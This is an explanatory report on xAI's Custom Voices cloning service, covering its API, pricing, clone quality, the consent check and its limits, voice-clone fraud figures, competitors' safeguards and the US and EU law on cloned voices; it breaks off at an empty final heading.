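A team can't replace the recording behind an existing voice, so to improve one it has to make a new voice, which gets a new ID. The safest order is to create the new voice, test it, switch the software over, and only then delete the old one. A team that already has 30 voices would need to free up a place first. Keeping the ID in a single setting makes the switch easier.

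#### Creating voices through the API

Only customers with an Enterprise contract can create voices through the API. Everyone else has to create them in the console, but can still use the finished voices in their software. A company that wants its customers to clone their own voices inside its app would therefore have to negotiate an Enterprise contract before launching the feature.

The audio file is the only required part of an API request to create a voice. These are the main errors:

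| Error | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | The clip is longer than 120 seconds, a label is invalid, or the team already has 30 voices | Check all three, since they share a code |
| 401 | The API key is missing or wrong | Correct the key |
| 403 | The team can't use Custom Voices, or has no Enterprise contract for creating them by API | Use the console or contact xAI |
| 404 | The voice doesn't exist or belongs to another team | Check the ID and whether a colleague deleted the voice |
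| 500 | xAI's server has a fault | Try again, waiting longer each time |

### What the speech costs

xAI charges for text to speech by the character and for live conversation by the minute. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* assumes that a minute of speech contains about 825 characters, which gives a reasonable estimate for an audiobook:

- Characters in ten hours: 10 × 60 × 825 = 495,000
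- At the launch rate: 495,000 × $4.20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $2.08
- At the October rate: 495,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $7.43

For 1,000 hours of calls, the sums are:

- At the launch rate: 60,000 minutes × $0.05 = $3,000
- At the October rate: 60,000 minutes × $0.08 = $4,800

The audiobook now costs about three and a half times as much, but a publisher would barely notice the extra $5. The calls cost 60% more, and that extra $1,800 might well matter to a business with a busy phone line. xAI also charges $0.004 for each text input during a live conversation, so sending one text message in each of 10,000 calls would add $40.

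#### When the prices rose

xAI has raised the price of text to speech from $4.20 to $15, so old articles may be out of date. xAI's own announcement, *Grok Speech to Text and Text to Speech APIs* (2026), doesn't show the change. It is dated April 17 but now lists $15, while a copy of the same post on devicebase still lists $4.20. The increase probably came soon after the launch of Custom Voices, because OpenRouter's listing, which has a release date of May 15, shows $15. xAI's release notes don't mention the increase.

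In mid-June, xAI's *Grok Voice* page still advertised live conversation at $0.05 a minute. On August 5, xAI pointed the model name grok-voice-latest at Grok Voice 2.0, which cost $0.08 a minute. eesel AI's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 pricing* explains that developers using that name would pay 60% more unless they switched to the old model's exact name first. According to SpaceXSI's release notes, the same name moved to Grok Voice 3.0 on October 14 without a price increase.

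Using an exact model name prevents surprises like this, at least until xAI retires the model. It also lets the team hear its custom voice on the new model before customers do, since the same clone may not sound identical on both models.

#### A cheaper way to handle calls

A developer can also build a phone agent from separate parts. Speech to text transcribes the caller, Grok 4.3 writes the reply, and text to speech reads it in the cloned voice. Suppose the agent speaks for half of the 1,000 hours and replies twice a minute. If each reply costs as much as the short help-desk reply priced earlier, with reasoning off, the bill would be:

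- Speech to text: 1,000 hours × $0.20 = $200
- Grok 4.3: 120,000 replies × $0.001125 = $135
- Text to speech: 500 × 60 × 825 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $371
- Total: $706

That is about 15% of the $4,800 for live conversation. Longer instructions or call histories would raise the cost of Grok 4.3, but the total would probably still be lower. This approach is slower, though, because Grok 4.3 alone takes more than a second to begin a reply and the other two steps add to that. The developer also has to handle callers who interrupt. It makes more sense for voicemail replies and simple booking lines than for natural conversation.

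### How good are the clones?

VentureBeat's launch article, *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price*, has the most useful first-hand account. The reporter found the clone "eerily identical" to their own voice and thought it pronounced new words as they would. This is encouraging, but it was one person's opinion of one clone, and the reporter knew which recording was artificial. xAI's announcement also includes a before-and-after sample from a SpaceX broadcast host, but xAI chose that sample.

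Artificial Analysis tests speech models by playing listeners two clips of the same text, without saying which models made them, and asking which sounds more natural. In late June, its *Speech Arena Leaderboard* had xAI's text to speech in fifth place with an Elo rating of 1200. By August 2, it ranked 27th of 92, with a rating of 1101, give or take 19 points.

xAI's rating fell by 99 points in six weeks, while most of the other models that appear in both versions moved by about ten. The August rating rested on only 561 samples, the fewest of any model. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the change, but it may have restarted the count with new clips or different voices. The drop therefore doesn't show that xAI's speech got much worse. The August figure is safer to use because it is newer and comes with a margin of error.

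Under the Elo formula, listeners would prefer xAI's speech to that of Simba 3.2, the August leader, about 32% of the time, and to that of Eleven v3, from the voice company ElevenLabs, about 40% of the time. xAI was roughly level with OpenAI's TTS-1 HD and three older ElevenLabs models. Simba 3.2 was also a third cheaper than xAI's speech, at $10 per million characters. Newer models have since raised the standard, and the leader in Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* was rated 1349 in late November.

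All of these ratings are for built-in voices. A company can choose attractive speakers for those and record them well, so the ratings are weak evidence of how closely its clones match an ordinary customer's voice. Artificial Analysis has a second test, the Controlled Voice Arena, in which every model clones the same professionally recorded speakers. xAI doesn't appear to have a score there, possibly because its identity check requires each speaker to read a passphrase, which a tester with only existing recordings couldn't provide.

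xAI has also published test results for live conversation. xAI's *Introducing Grok Voice 2.0* gives that model an overall score of 82.9% on Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with 75.7% for Grok Voice 1.0 and 79.1% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1. These tests cover skills such as reasoning about spoken questions and taking turns. They are helpful for choosing a phone agent, but not for judging whether a clone sounds like the right person.

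#### Testing a clone

A team can run its own blind test in an afternoon. The speaker records 20 new sentences, and the team generates the same sentences with the clone. People who know the speaker then hear each pair in random order and pick the real recording. If they are right about half the time, they can't tell the difference. With 100 answers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way.

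A clone can resemble the speaker closely and still read badly, so it is worth testing pronunciation separately. Artificial Analysis uses four kinds of difficult text, which make a good checklist:

- words with two pronunciations, such as "wound"
- shorthand, such as "6'2"" or "Chapter XVII"
- codes and email addresses
- names of places, brands and products

For a phone agent, listeners should hear the clone over an actual phone line. Poor sound quality may hide small flaws in the voice, but it can also make a misread booking code harder to catch.

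### How xAI compares with other voice products

At launch, xAI's main advantage was price. Build Fast with AI's *xAI Voice Cloning API* (2026) calculated that ElevenLabs cost 14 to 28 times as much, at $60 to $120 per million characters. xAI now charges $15, so on those figures ElevenLabs costs only four to eight times as much. OpenAI's TTS-1 also costs $15, so xAI is no longer cheaper than it.

In a table, VentureBeat instead compared xAI's live conversation service with products that only read text aloud. A live service also has to process speech and generate replies, so the comparison does little to help someone choose a narrator.

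The table below uses Artificial Analysis's August prices for xAI's rivals. Fish Audio S2 Pro was the highest-rated model with published weights.

| Product | Sample needed | Who can clone a voice | Price per million characters | Ten-hour audiobook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Up to 120 seconds | US customers outside Illinois | $15 | $7.43 |
| OpenAI | Up to 60 seconds, plus a consent phrase | Customers approved through its sales team | $15 (TTS-1) | $7.43 |
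| ElevenLabs | 1–2 minutes, or at least 30 for a professional clone (2025 guidance) | Paying subscribers | $50–$100 | $24.75–$49.50 |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | Typically 10–30 seconds | Anyone who can run the model | $15 through its maker's API | $7.43 |

For a single audiobook, the largest price difference in the table is about $42. Paying someone $30 an hour to check ten hours of audio would cost $300, so a voice that needs fewer corrections could easily be worth the higher price. Price matters more to a company that produces hundreds of hours a month.

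xAI is easier to get into than OpenAI. OpenAI limits voices made from recordings to eligible customers and allows 20 per organization, while xAI gives any eligible US customer 30. The $15 price for OpenAI may also be too low for a clone, because its guide uses a newer model, gpt-realtime-2.1-mini, to read text in a custom voice. OpenAI does let all API customers create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent. This would suit a company that wants a distinctive voice but doesn't need to copy a real person. These voices work only in GPT-Live, OpenAI's live conversation service.

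ElevenLabs is the more obvious choice for a narrator who can supply a long recording, since its professional clones are trained on much more audio. Eleven v3 also did better than xAI in the blind test, although that test didn't involve clones.

An open-weight model gives a company the most control. The recordings can stay on its own servers, and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model. But the company needs suitable hardware and people to maintain it, and it would have to collect and record each speaker's consent itself. It should also check the license, because some open models don't permit commercial use without a separate agreement.

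## Judging how far the consent check prevents misuse

xAI's consent check probably deters casual misuse of Custom Voices, but outsiders can't tell how well it would stop a determined fraudster. xAI claims that customers can't clone anyone else's voice. However, it hasn't published the check's error rates, and its instructions for Enterprise customers don't mention the check. Research on similar technology suggests that comparing voices is a poor way to catch synthetic speech.

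### How the two stages work

The check uses the passphrase and the longer sample that the speaker records in the console. According to SpaceXSI's announcement, it has two stages:

1. **Passphrase check.** xAI's speech to text software transcribes the phrase while the speaker reads it and compares the transcript with the expected words.
2. **Speaker similarity.** xAI converts the phrase and the sample into speaker embeddings, lists of numbers that describe how a voice sounds. If the two lists are similar enough, xAI treats the recordings as the work of one person.

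Neither stage establishes who that person is, because xAI compares the two recordings only with each other, not with an identity document or a recording it already trusts.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, explain how speaker embeddings work. A neural network learns to tell apart the many speakers in its training data. It measures the sound of a new recording in short slices, then combines the measurements into one list of fixed length. Software often compares two such lists by their cosine similarity:

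similarity = sum of the products of matching numbers ÷ (length of list A × length of list B)

"Length" here means the square root of the sum of the squares. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. If the phrase gives (3, 4) and the sample gives (4, 3):

- Sum of products: (3 × 4) + (4 × 3) = 24
- Length of each list: √(3² + 4²) = 5
- Similarity: 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

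The highest possible score is 1. xAI hasn't disclosed which measure it uses or what score a speaker needs.

Two recordings of one person never give exactly the same embedding. Yang and colleagues argue that the word "voiceprint" misleadingly likens a voice to a fingerprint, because a voice changes with mood, health, age and speaking style, and different people's voices overlap. Embeddings also retain traces of the words, the microphone and the length of the recording. A speaker who reads the phrase into a laptop and records the sample in a studio could therefore fail the check. Using the same microphone and room for both is safer. A narrator who reads the phrase normally and then records the sample as a cartoon character may fail too.

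### Choosing a threshold

Any check of this kind needs a threshold, the lowest similarity score that counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances, where recordings from different people pass as a match, but increases false rejections, where honest speakers are turned away.

#### Example: three possible thresholds

The figures in this table are invented for illustration and are not xAI's.

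| Threshold | Honest speakers rejected | Mismatched speakers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 0.60 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 9% | 0.3% |

Suppose 10,000 people try to create a voice, and 100 of them submit recordings of two different people. The results would be:

| Threshold | Honest speakers rejected | Mismatched speakers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9,900 × 0.5% = 50 | 100 × 8% = 8 |
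| 0.60 | 9,900 × 2% = 198 | 100 × 2% = 2 |
| 0.70 | 9,900 × 9% = 891 | 100 × 0.3% = 0.3 |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 would prevent about two wrongful clones and turn away nearly 700 more honest customers. A company that wants sign-ups has a reason to choose a lower threshold, although it could let rejected customers try again or have a person review doubtful cases.

Researchers often summarize a system by its equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common. In the example, that is 2%. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested eleven publicly available speech models on recordings of 100 public figures. The best four had equal error rates below 2%, while another widely used model had a rate of 12%. Even if xAI uses one of the better models, its actual error rates depend on its threshold and the quality of customers' recordings.

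### Do xAI's claims hold up?

xAI's product page states, "Only you can clone your voice." Taken literally, this can't be right, because xAI also suggests that companies use the service for their chief executive's speeches. An executive can presumably read the phrase into an account that an employee manages. A fairer reading is that nobody can clone a voice unless its owner takes part.

Some coverage repeated the claim without testing it. For example, The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature turns a minute of speech* cites xAI as saying that cloning another person's voice is impossible. Nobody appears to have published an independent test.

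#### Existing recordings

The product page suggests that customers can upload a recording. If so, the announcement's claim about existing recordings is wrong, but the check could still protect other people. For example, an author might upload a chapter recorded last year and read a new phrase today, and xAI could compare the two. Uploads would, however, remove the assurance that the speaker made the sample for cloning.

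The rule against existing recordings also conflicts with one of xAI's suggested uses, creating voices for people who have lost the ability to speak, because they can't read a passphrase aloud. Unless xAI makes exceptions, people who expect to lose their voice need to create the clone while they can still pass the check.

#### The Enterprise route

The announcement describes the two-stage check as applying to "every custom voice", but SpaceXSI's developer guide, updated on October 15, doesn't mention the check. The Enterprise API has no field for a passphrase recording, and its list of errors doesn't include a failed voice match.

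xAI may still check these voices. It could review each customer before enabling the feature, require customers by contract to collect consent, or run a check that the guide leaves out. The contract is itself a partial safeguard, because xAI knows which company it is dealing with. But an outsider can't tell whether an Enterprise voice has passed the same check as one from the console.

The difference matters most for apps that let members of the public clone their voices, since these apps need the Enterprise route. A company planning one could ask xAI:

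- whether xAI runs the two-stage check on API uploads or expects the company to do it
- how often the check accepts two different people, and how often it rejects one person
- whether it looks for synthetic speech as well as comparing voices
- whether xAI keeps the passphrase recording, and for how long

### Does comparing voices catch synthetic speech?

Deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker is a different task from deciding whether a recording is synthetic. The more closely a clone resembles its source, the more likely speaker-comparison software is to match them. Tang and Groh expect that a bank's voice login, if trained in the usual way, would accept clones as the customer.

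That is the researchers' expectation, not a measured rate, but their data point the same way. The test treats a clone and its source as the same speaker. The published error rates appear to cover clones as well as real recordings, and if they do, it is possible to work out how many clones the best models accepted:

- Same-speaker pairs: 900, of which 400 include a clone
- Most pairs a model with an error rate below 2% could reject: 900 × 2% = 18
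- Clones accepted, even if all 18 rejected pairs included one: 400 − 18 = 382, or about 95%

The models' high similarity scores also overstated how alike clones sounded to people. Tang and Groh used real recordings to estimate how often listeners would judge a pair with a given similarity score to be the same speaker. These estimates were too high for synthetic recordings with high scores. This happened with all eleven models, but nearly all the clones came from one commercial system, so the size of the effect may differ for other systems.

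A consent check therefore needs a separate detector for synthetic speech. Researchers have built large collections of real and fake recordings for training such detectors. xAI publicly mentions only transcription and speaker comparison. It may run a detector without saying so, but customers have no basis for assuming it does.

### Can people tell a clone from the real speaker?

Listeners often mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker's. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played participants pairs of clips and asked whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median participant answered "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for clips of two different people with similar voices.

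Tang and Groh ran a much larger study, with 1,290 listeners and nearly 125,000 judgments. The table shows how often listeners thought they were hearing one person.

| What listeners heard | Answered "same" |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person, made on different occasions | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 26% |
| A real recording and a clone of a different person | 27% |

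In both studies, clones received roughly 85% as many "same" answers as genuine recordings did. The figure for clones was much lower in this study (59%, compared with 83% in the earlier one), but these listeners were also less sure about real recordings. Either result is a concern for anyone who relies on recognizing a voice, because a fraudster doesn't need to convince everyone.

Listeners make many mistakes even when asked directly whether a voice is artificial, a question that makes them more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary call. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies found accuracy between 60% and 80%. Guessing would give 50% if half the clips were fake. The method used to make the clones can change average accuracy by up to 20%. Listeners do better with training or when they hear their native language,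 but a background in computing doesn't help.

People who know the speaker well may be better at spotting a clone. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that its listeners had never heard the speakers before, while people form detailed impressions of the voices of partners and friends. That familiarity may offer some protection against a fake call from a relative, though a frightened listener on a poor phone line may not listen carefully. It offers less protection against a fake call from a senior manager whom an employee has heard only twice.

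### How much fraud involves cloned voices?

Official US figures show that voice-cloning fraud happens, but not how common it is. The FBI tracked AI separately for the first time in its 2025 internet crime report. The table uses that report's figures as reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site.

| Type of fraud | Reported losses in 2025 |
|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion |
| Complaints that mention AI | $893 million |
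| Investment fraud that mentions AI | $632 million |
| Business email fraud that mentions AI | $30 million |
| Fake emergencies with a cloned relative's voice | Just over $5 million |

Only the last row is specifically about cloned voices, and it makes up less than 1% of the AI total. The other AI categories can also involve voice cloning, but they include written messages, fake profiles and videos. In business email fraud, for example, a criminal might follow a fake email from the chief executive with a call in the executive's cloned voice.

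All the AI figures are probably too low, because the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentions AI. A victim who still believes the voice was real wouldn't mention AI. Some people may also blame AI wrongly, but that error is probably smaller.

People arguing about voice cloning often cite a much bigger number, the $3.5 billion in reported losses to imposter scams that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counted in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. That total covers scams by text, email, social media and other means, with or without AI, so it isn't an estimate of the harm from cloned voices.

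Dollar losses also leave out political and personal harm. In 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. In 2025, someone impersonated Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The official figures don't identify which company's software made the voice, so xAI's share of the problem can't be calculated from them.

### What other providers require

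In March 2025, Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, reviewed six voice-cloning services in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and found that four didn't take basic steps to prevent unauthorized cloning. Researchers could easily use those four to clone voices from publicly available audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

The table compares xAI and OpenAI with five of the six services. The older entries describe the products as of March 2025, according to NBC Miami's report on the review.

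| Provider | What it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, through the console | A passphrase in a voice that matches the sample | No published error rates |
| xAI, through the Enterprise API | A contract and an audio file | Unclear whether the same check applies |
| OpenAI | Approval as a customer, and a consent statement in a voice that matches the sample | No error rates in its guide |
| Resemble AI (2025) | A recording made in real time | Testers got around it easily |
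| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify (2025) | A ticked box confirming permission | Depends on the customer's honesty |

The sixth service, Descript, did best. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that the other five had safeguards that were easy to bypass. ElevenLabs told the publication that it screened customers, blocked some public figures' voices and used a voice CAPTCHA, a spoken test. These measures may not have covered every type of clone it sold, since the reviewers only had to tick a box.

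As described, xAI's console check is better than what most of these services had in 2025. But the failure at Resemble AI shows that a rule that sounds strict can be easy to get around, and we can't know whether xAI's is harder to bypass without testing it.

#### How OpenAI's consent recording differs

OpenAI requires the speaker to read a set statement saying that they own the voice and agree to let OpenAI make a synthetic version of it. The statement is available in 16 languages. OpenAI rejects the recording if the wording differs or if the voice doesn't match the sample. Its API has a separate step for uploading this consent recording, so every developer can see the requirement.

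The statement gives OpenAI clear evidence of what the speaker agreed to, which the unrelated words in xAI's example don't provide. Words that change each time would be harder to find in an old recording, but xAI doesn't say whether its phrase changes. The best check would probably be an explicit statement of consent followed by a few unpredictable words.

OpenAI's other advantage is that it restricts access, which makes fraud through an anonymous account much harder. The restriction also keeps out many honest small customers, such as an author who wants to narrate one book.

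#### What has happened since the review

Consumer Reports told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that many services hadn't taken even simple precautions, such as having speakers read a consent script or collecting identifying information from customers. In August, it delivered a petition with more than 75,000 signatures asking the FTC to investigate companies with weak safeguards (Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*).

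Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (July 2026), written with UCLA law students, asks federal and state authorities to investigate Speechify, one of the six services. By then, Speechify was asking users to read a script, which seems better than the ticked box. But the complaint alleges that Speechify's software doesn't compare the recording with the script. The complaint's allegations come from an advocacy group and aren't a regulator's findings.

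If the allegation is accurate, the transcription stage in xAI's check addresses this weakness. The case also shows why a description of a safeguard isn't enough, since a user who sees a script on screen will assume that the software checks it.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that a provider adds to generated audio. Listeners can't hear it, but the provider's software can look for it later. For example, if a newspaper receives an apparent recording of a politician taking a bribe, a watermark could show that the audio came from a particular company's voice model.

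Watermarks don't prevent cloning, and they help only if somebody checks for them. A grandparent who gets a frightening phone call won't run the audio through a detector before responding. Editing or compressing the file may also weaken the watermark, depending on the method. A missing watermark proves very little, because the audio could have come from a model that doesn't add one.

xAI's announcement, product page and developer guide for Custom Voices don't mention watermarks, so a business may not be able to prove later whether a clip came from xAI. OpenAI tells customers who create voices from written descriptions to disclose that the speech is AI-generated and to preserve any watermarks or similar markers, though this doesn't mean every file has one.

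### Does one provider's check make a difference?

If xAI's check blocks a fraudster, they can use an open-weight voice model instead, which anyone with suitable hardware can run without asking the speaker or the model's maker. Social Media Today argued in May that AI tools will inevitably produce more fakes and that xAI's process adds no major new risk, though it still expected people to misuse the service.

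Open models can include consent checks too. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a "voice consent gate" and provides example code. But a person who runs a model on their own computer can usually skip the gate, so it mainly helps developers who already want to act responsibly.

The best reply is that most people take the easy route. As the Consumer Federation of America argues, making a convincing clone used to require technical knowledge and a willingness to use shady websites, while a commercial service makes it quick and simple. Price is no obstacle either. At xAI's October rate, a 30-second message costs less than a cent:

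825 characters a minute × 0.5 minutes × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.006

The consent check is one of the few things that could stop an impulsive user, such as a student who wants to humiliate a teacher. Many of these users would probably give up instead of learning to run an open model. An organized fraud ring wouldn't give up, because once it had set up its own software, it could use it for thousands of calls.

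Consumer Reports' reviewer took a similar view in an interview with Claburn for The Register. She or he acknowledged that open-source tools complicate the problem but still considered company safeguards worthwhile. This seems right, because the check takes an honest customer about a minute and doesn't have to stop much misuse to justify that. The size of the benefit is unknown, since the fraud figures don't show which tools criminals used or how many people a consent check turned away.

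Even a perfect check would cover only the creation of the voice. Afterwards, anyone with access to the team's account or API key may be able to make the clone say things the speaker never approved. A company that clones its chief executive's voice should limit who can use it, replace any key that leaks, and delete the voice when it no longer needs it. Deleting the voice also removes the reference recording from xAI, so the company needs its own record of the executive's consent, which the law may also require.

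The same company should stop treating a familiar voice as authorization. If someone who sounds like the chief executive calls to ask for an urgent payment, the employee can hang up and call back on a number the company already has. This works whether the voice came from xAI, another provider or an open model, even if the employee can't tell that it's cloned.

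## Meeting the law on cloned voices

A company that clones a voice should have the speaker's written permission for each planned use. If it uses the clone to phone people, it usually needs permission from the people it calls too. The United States has no general federal law on cloned voices, so the rules depend largely on the state. xAI's terms make the customer responsible for obtaining the necessary consents. According to SpaceXSI's developer guide, Custom Voices is available only in the United States, and not in Illinois.

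### Why not Illinois?

xAI gives no reason for leaving out Illinois, but the state's biometric privacy law is the likeliest one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) applies to voiceprints as well as fingerprints and face scans. Before a company collects any of these, it must:

- tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data
- state in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep and use it
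- get a written release, for which an electronic signature is enough

The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. It must destroy the data when the data has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Selling the data or otherwise profiting from it is illegal even if the person agrees.

What makes the law expensive is that anyone whose rights a company violates can sue, without waiting for a regulator. Counsel Stack's *Right of action* (2026) shows this right still in place. A successful claimant gets $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is higher, plus legal fees. Since 2024, repeated collection of the same data from one person by the same method has counted as a single violation. The total can still be large. If xAI had 10,000 speakers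 in Illinois and collected their voiceprints unlawfully, it could owe:

- If negligent: 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million
- If reckless: 10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million

The Act doesn't define "voiceprint", and an ordinary recording may not be one. The speaker embeddings in xAI's consent check are more likely to count, although xAI could argue that it doesn't use them to identify the speaker. Texas also regulates voiceprints, but only its attorney general can sue, and xAI offers Custom Voices there. That fits the idea that xAI keeps the product out of Illinois because of private lawsuits.

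The guide doesn't explain whether the restriction depends on the customer's location, the speaker's, or both. An Indiana publisher with a narrator in Chicago should get a written answer from xAI before recording anything. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also forbids customers from offering the service where xAI does not, so a company that builds voice cloning into its own app would need to keep out users in Illinois and abroad. Selling a finished audiobook there is probably different, but the policy doesn't address it.

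### Recording a speaker

California and New York both limit contracts that let a digital replica of a person do work the person would otherwise have done in person. Section 927 of California's Labor Code and section 5-302 of New York's General Obligations Law both took effect on January 1, 2025. Under either law, a clause allowing such a replica is unenforceable if the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had no lawyer or union in the negotiation.

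A clause that allows a studio to use a narrator's voice "in any media for any purpose" is therefore risky. A clause that limits this use to the English editions of three named books and one trailer is much safer. A specific description is worth writing even if the narrator has a lawyer, because it also prevents arguments later.

Legislators passed these laws largely because actors were worried about AI, but California's wording applies to personal and professional services in general. A receptionist whose cloned voice answers the phone could well have the same protection as an actor.

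### Using the voice

Courts dealt with imitated voices long before AI voice cloning. After the singer Bette Midler turned down a Ford commercial, the advertising agency hired someone to imitate her. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court ruled that deliberately imitating a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could violate her rights under California law.

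#### The Lovo case

More recently, the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a company that sold AI voices. The facts below are their allegations, which the court had to assume were true at that stage of the case.

Lovo hired both actors through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, without revealing its name. It paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings that it promised to use only for research. It paid Sage $400 to record what it described as test scripts for radio ads, for internal use. The actors later heard a podcast whose narrator sounded just like Lehrman, and discovered that Lovo was selling clones of their voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

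Lovo asked the court to dismiss the whole case. The federal judge in New York, Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, allowed part of it to continue:

| Claim | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Using a voice commercially without written consent, under New York's Civil Rights Law | Continued |
| Breach of contract | Continued |
| Breach of state consumer protection law | Continued |
| Copyright: Lovo's use of Sage's original recordings | Continued |
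| Copyright: training the AI on the recordings | Dismissed, but the actors could add detail and try again |
| Copyright: new speech in the cloned voices | Dismissed |

The New York law requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's voice for advertising or trade. Lovo argued that the law didn't cover digital copies of living people. Judge Oetken disagreed, and also rejected the idea that giving a clone a made-up name avoids liability. People normally have one year to sue from when the material first came out, but a clone keeps producing new speech. Oetken thought it plausible that the new clips restarted that period.

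The actors' only agreements with Lovo were chat messages, but those were enough for the contract claim to continue. The judge also found it plausible that the promises in the chat overrode Fiverr's standard license, which would have allowed wider use. A producer who hires a speaker informally and types "this is just for a test" may therefore be setting a binding limit on how the recording can be used.

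Copyright helped the actors less because it protects a particular recording, not the voice itself. New sentences in an imitated voice don't copy the recording, however good the imitation is. So a company that owns the copyright in an old training video still needs the presenter's permission before cloning the voice in it.

The case has not reached a final judgment. According to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026), the judge paused it on May 28, 2026, after Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company closes and sells what it owns. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, which is not much for a lawsuit that seeks to represent many voice actors. This suggests a risk for businesses that use cloned voices, because a speaker has more reason to pursue them if the company that made the clone can't pay.

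#### Tennessee

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) took effect on July 1, 2024. It protects everyone's voice, not just musicians', and its definition of "voice" includes a simulation that listeners can readily link to a particular person. Anyone who makes a person's voice available to the public knowing that the person hasn't authorized it can be sued. The Act also covers companies that supply software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorized copies of particular people. That description obviously fits a website selling clones of famous singers, but it seems a poor fit for a general voice-cloning service with a consent check.

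### Making phone calls

Before a company phones people with a cloned voice, it needs their consent as well as the speaker's. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". On February 8, 2024, a few weeks after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced a ruling that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act.

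Under the FCC's rules, a business generally needs the recipient's prior consent for informational calls to a mobile phone, such as delivery updates, and written consent for marketing calls. The message must identify the business, and a marketing call must also offer a way to opt out of future calls. The recipient can sue for $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

These rules apply to calls the company makes. If a customer rings a help line and an AI agent answers in a cloned voice, this law doesn't require consent, because the customer placed the call. If the agent later rings the customer back, the rules apply.

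The FCC's ruling is less secure than it was in 2024. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of this law. A court could decide that a cloned voice isn't "artificial," but the ordinary meaning of the word makes that unlikely.

### Telling listeners

Even a US company may have to follow the EU's disclosure rules, because the EU AI Act can apply to a business outside the EU if people there use what its AI system produces. Article 50 of the Act has three duties that matter for cloned voices:

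- A provider, the company that supplies an AI system under its own name, must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.
- A provider of a system that generates audio must mark the audio in a form that software can detect.
- A company that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The definition includes audio that resembles a real person and would falsely seem authentic.

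People must get this information clearly, at the latest when they first hear the audio or start talking to the system. For a speech in a chief executive's cloned voice, one sentence at the start would be enough, such as "This is an AI version of Dana Lee's voice." Works that are obviously artistic or satirical can disclose this less intrusively. A business that builds a phone agent on xAI's service and sells it under its own name may count as a provider and take on those duties as well.

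The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 50. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks, so companies should check the current official text for that deadline. The proposal didn't delay the duty to disclose deepfakes, and a company with listeners in the EU should assume that duty applies now.

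### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES bill would give people a federal right over their own voice and appearance, but it doesn't appear to have become law as of early December 2026. Legislators reintroduced it on May 20, and Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts this as its fourth appearance in about three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026).

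On September 30, Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, though he had voted for the bill in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he was concerned about free speech, including whether the bill could apply to satire. The Senate could still hold an ordinary vote, but if the bill isn't law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

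The bill is still a useful guide for contracts. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a summary by the adult entertainment industry's trade group, explains that a license to use a living person's voice would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses specifically and last no more than ten years. A careful contract would meet these conditions anyway.

### What xAI's terms put on the customer

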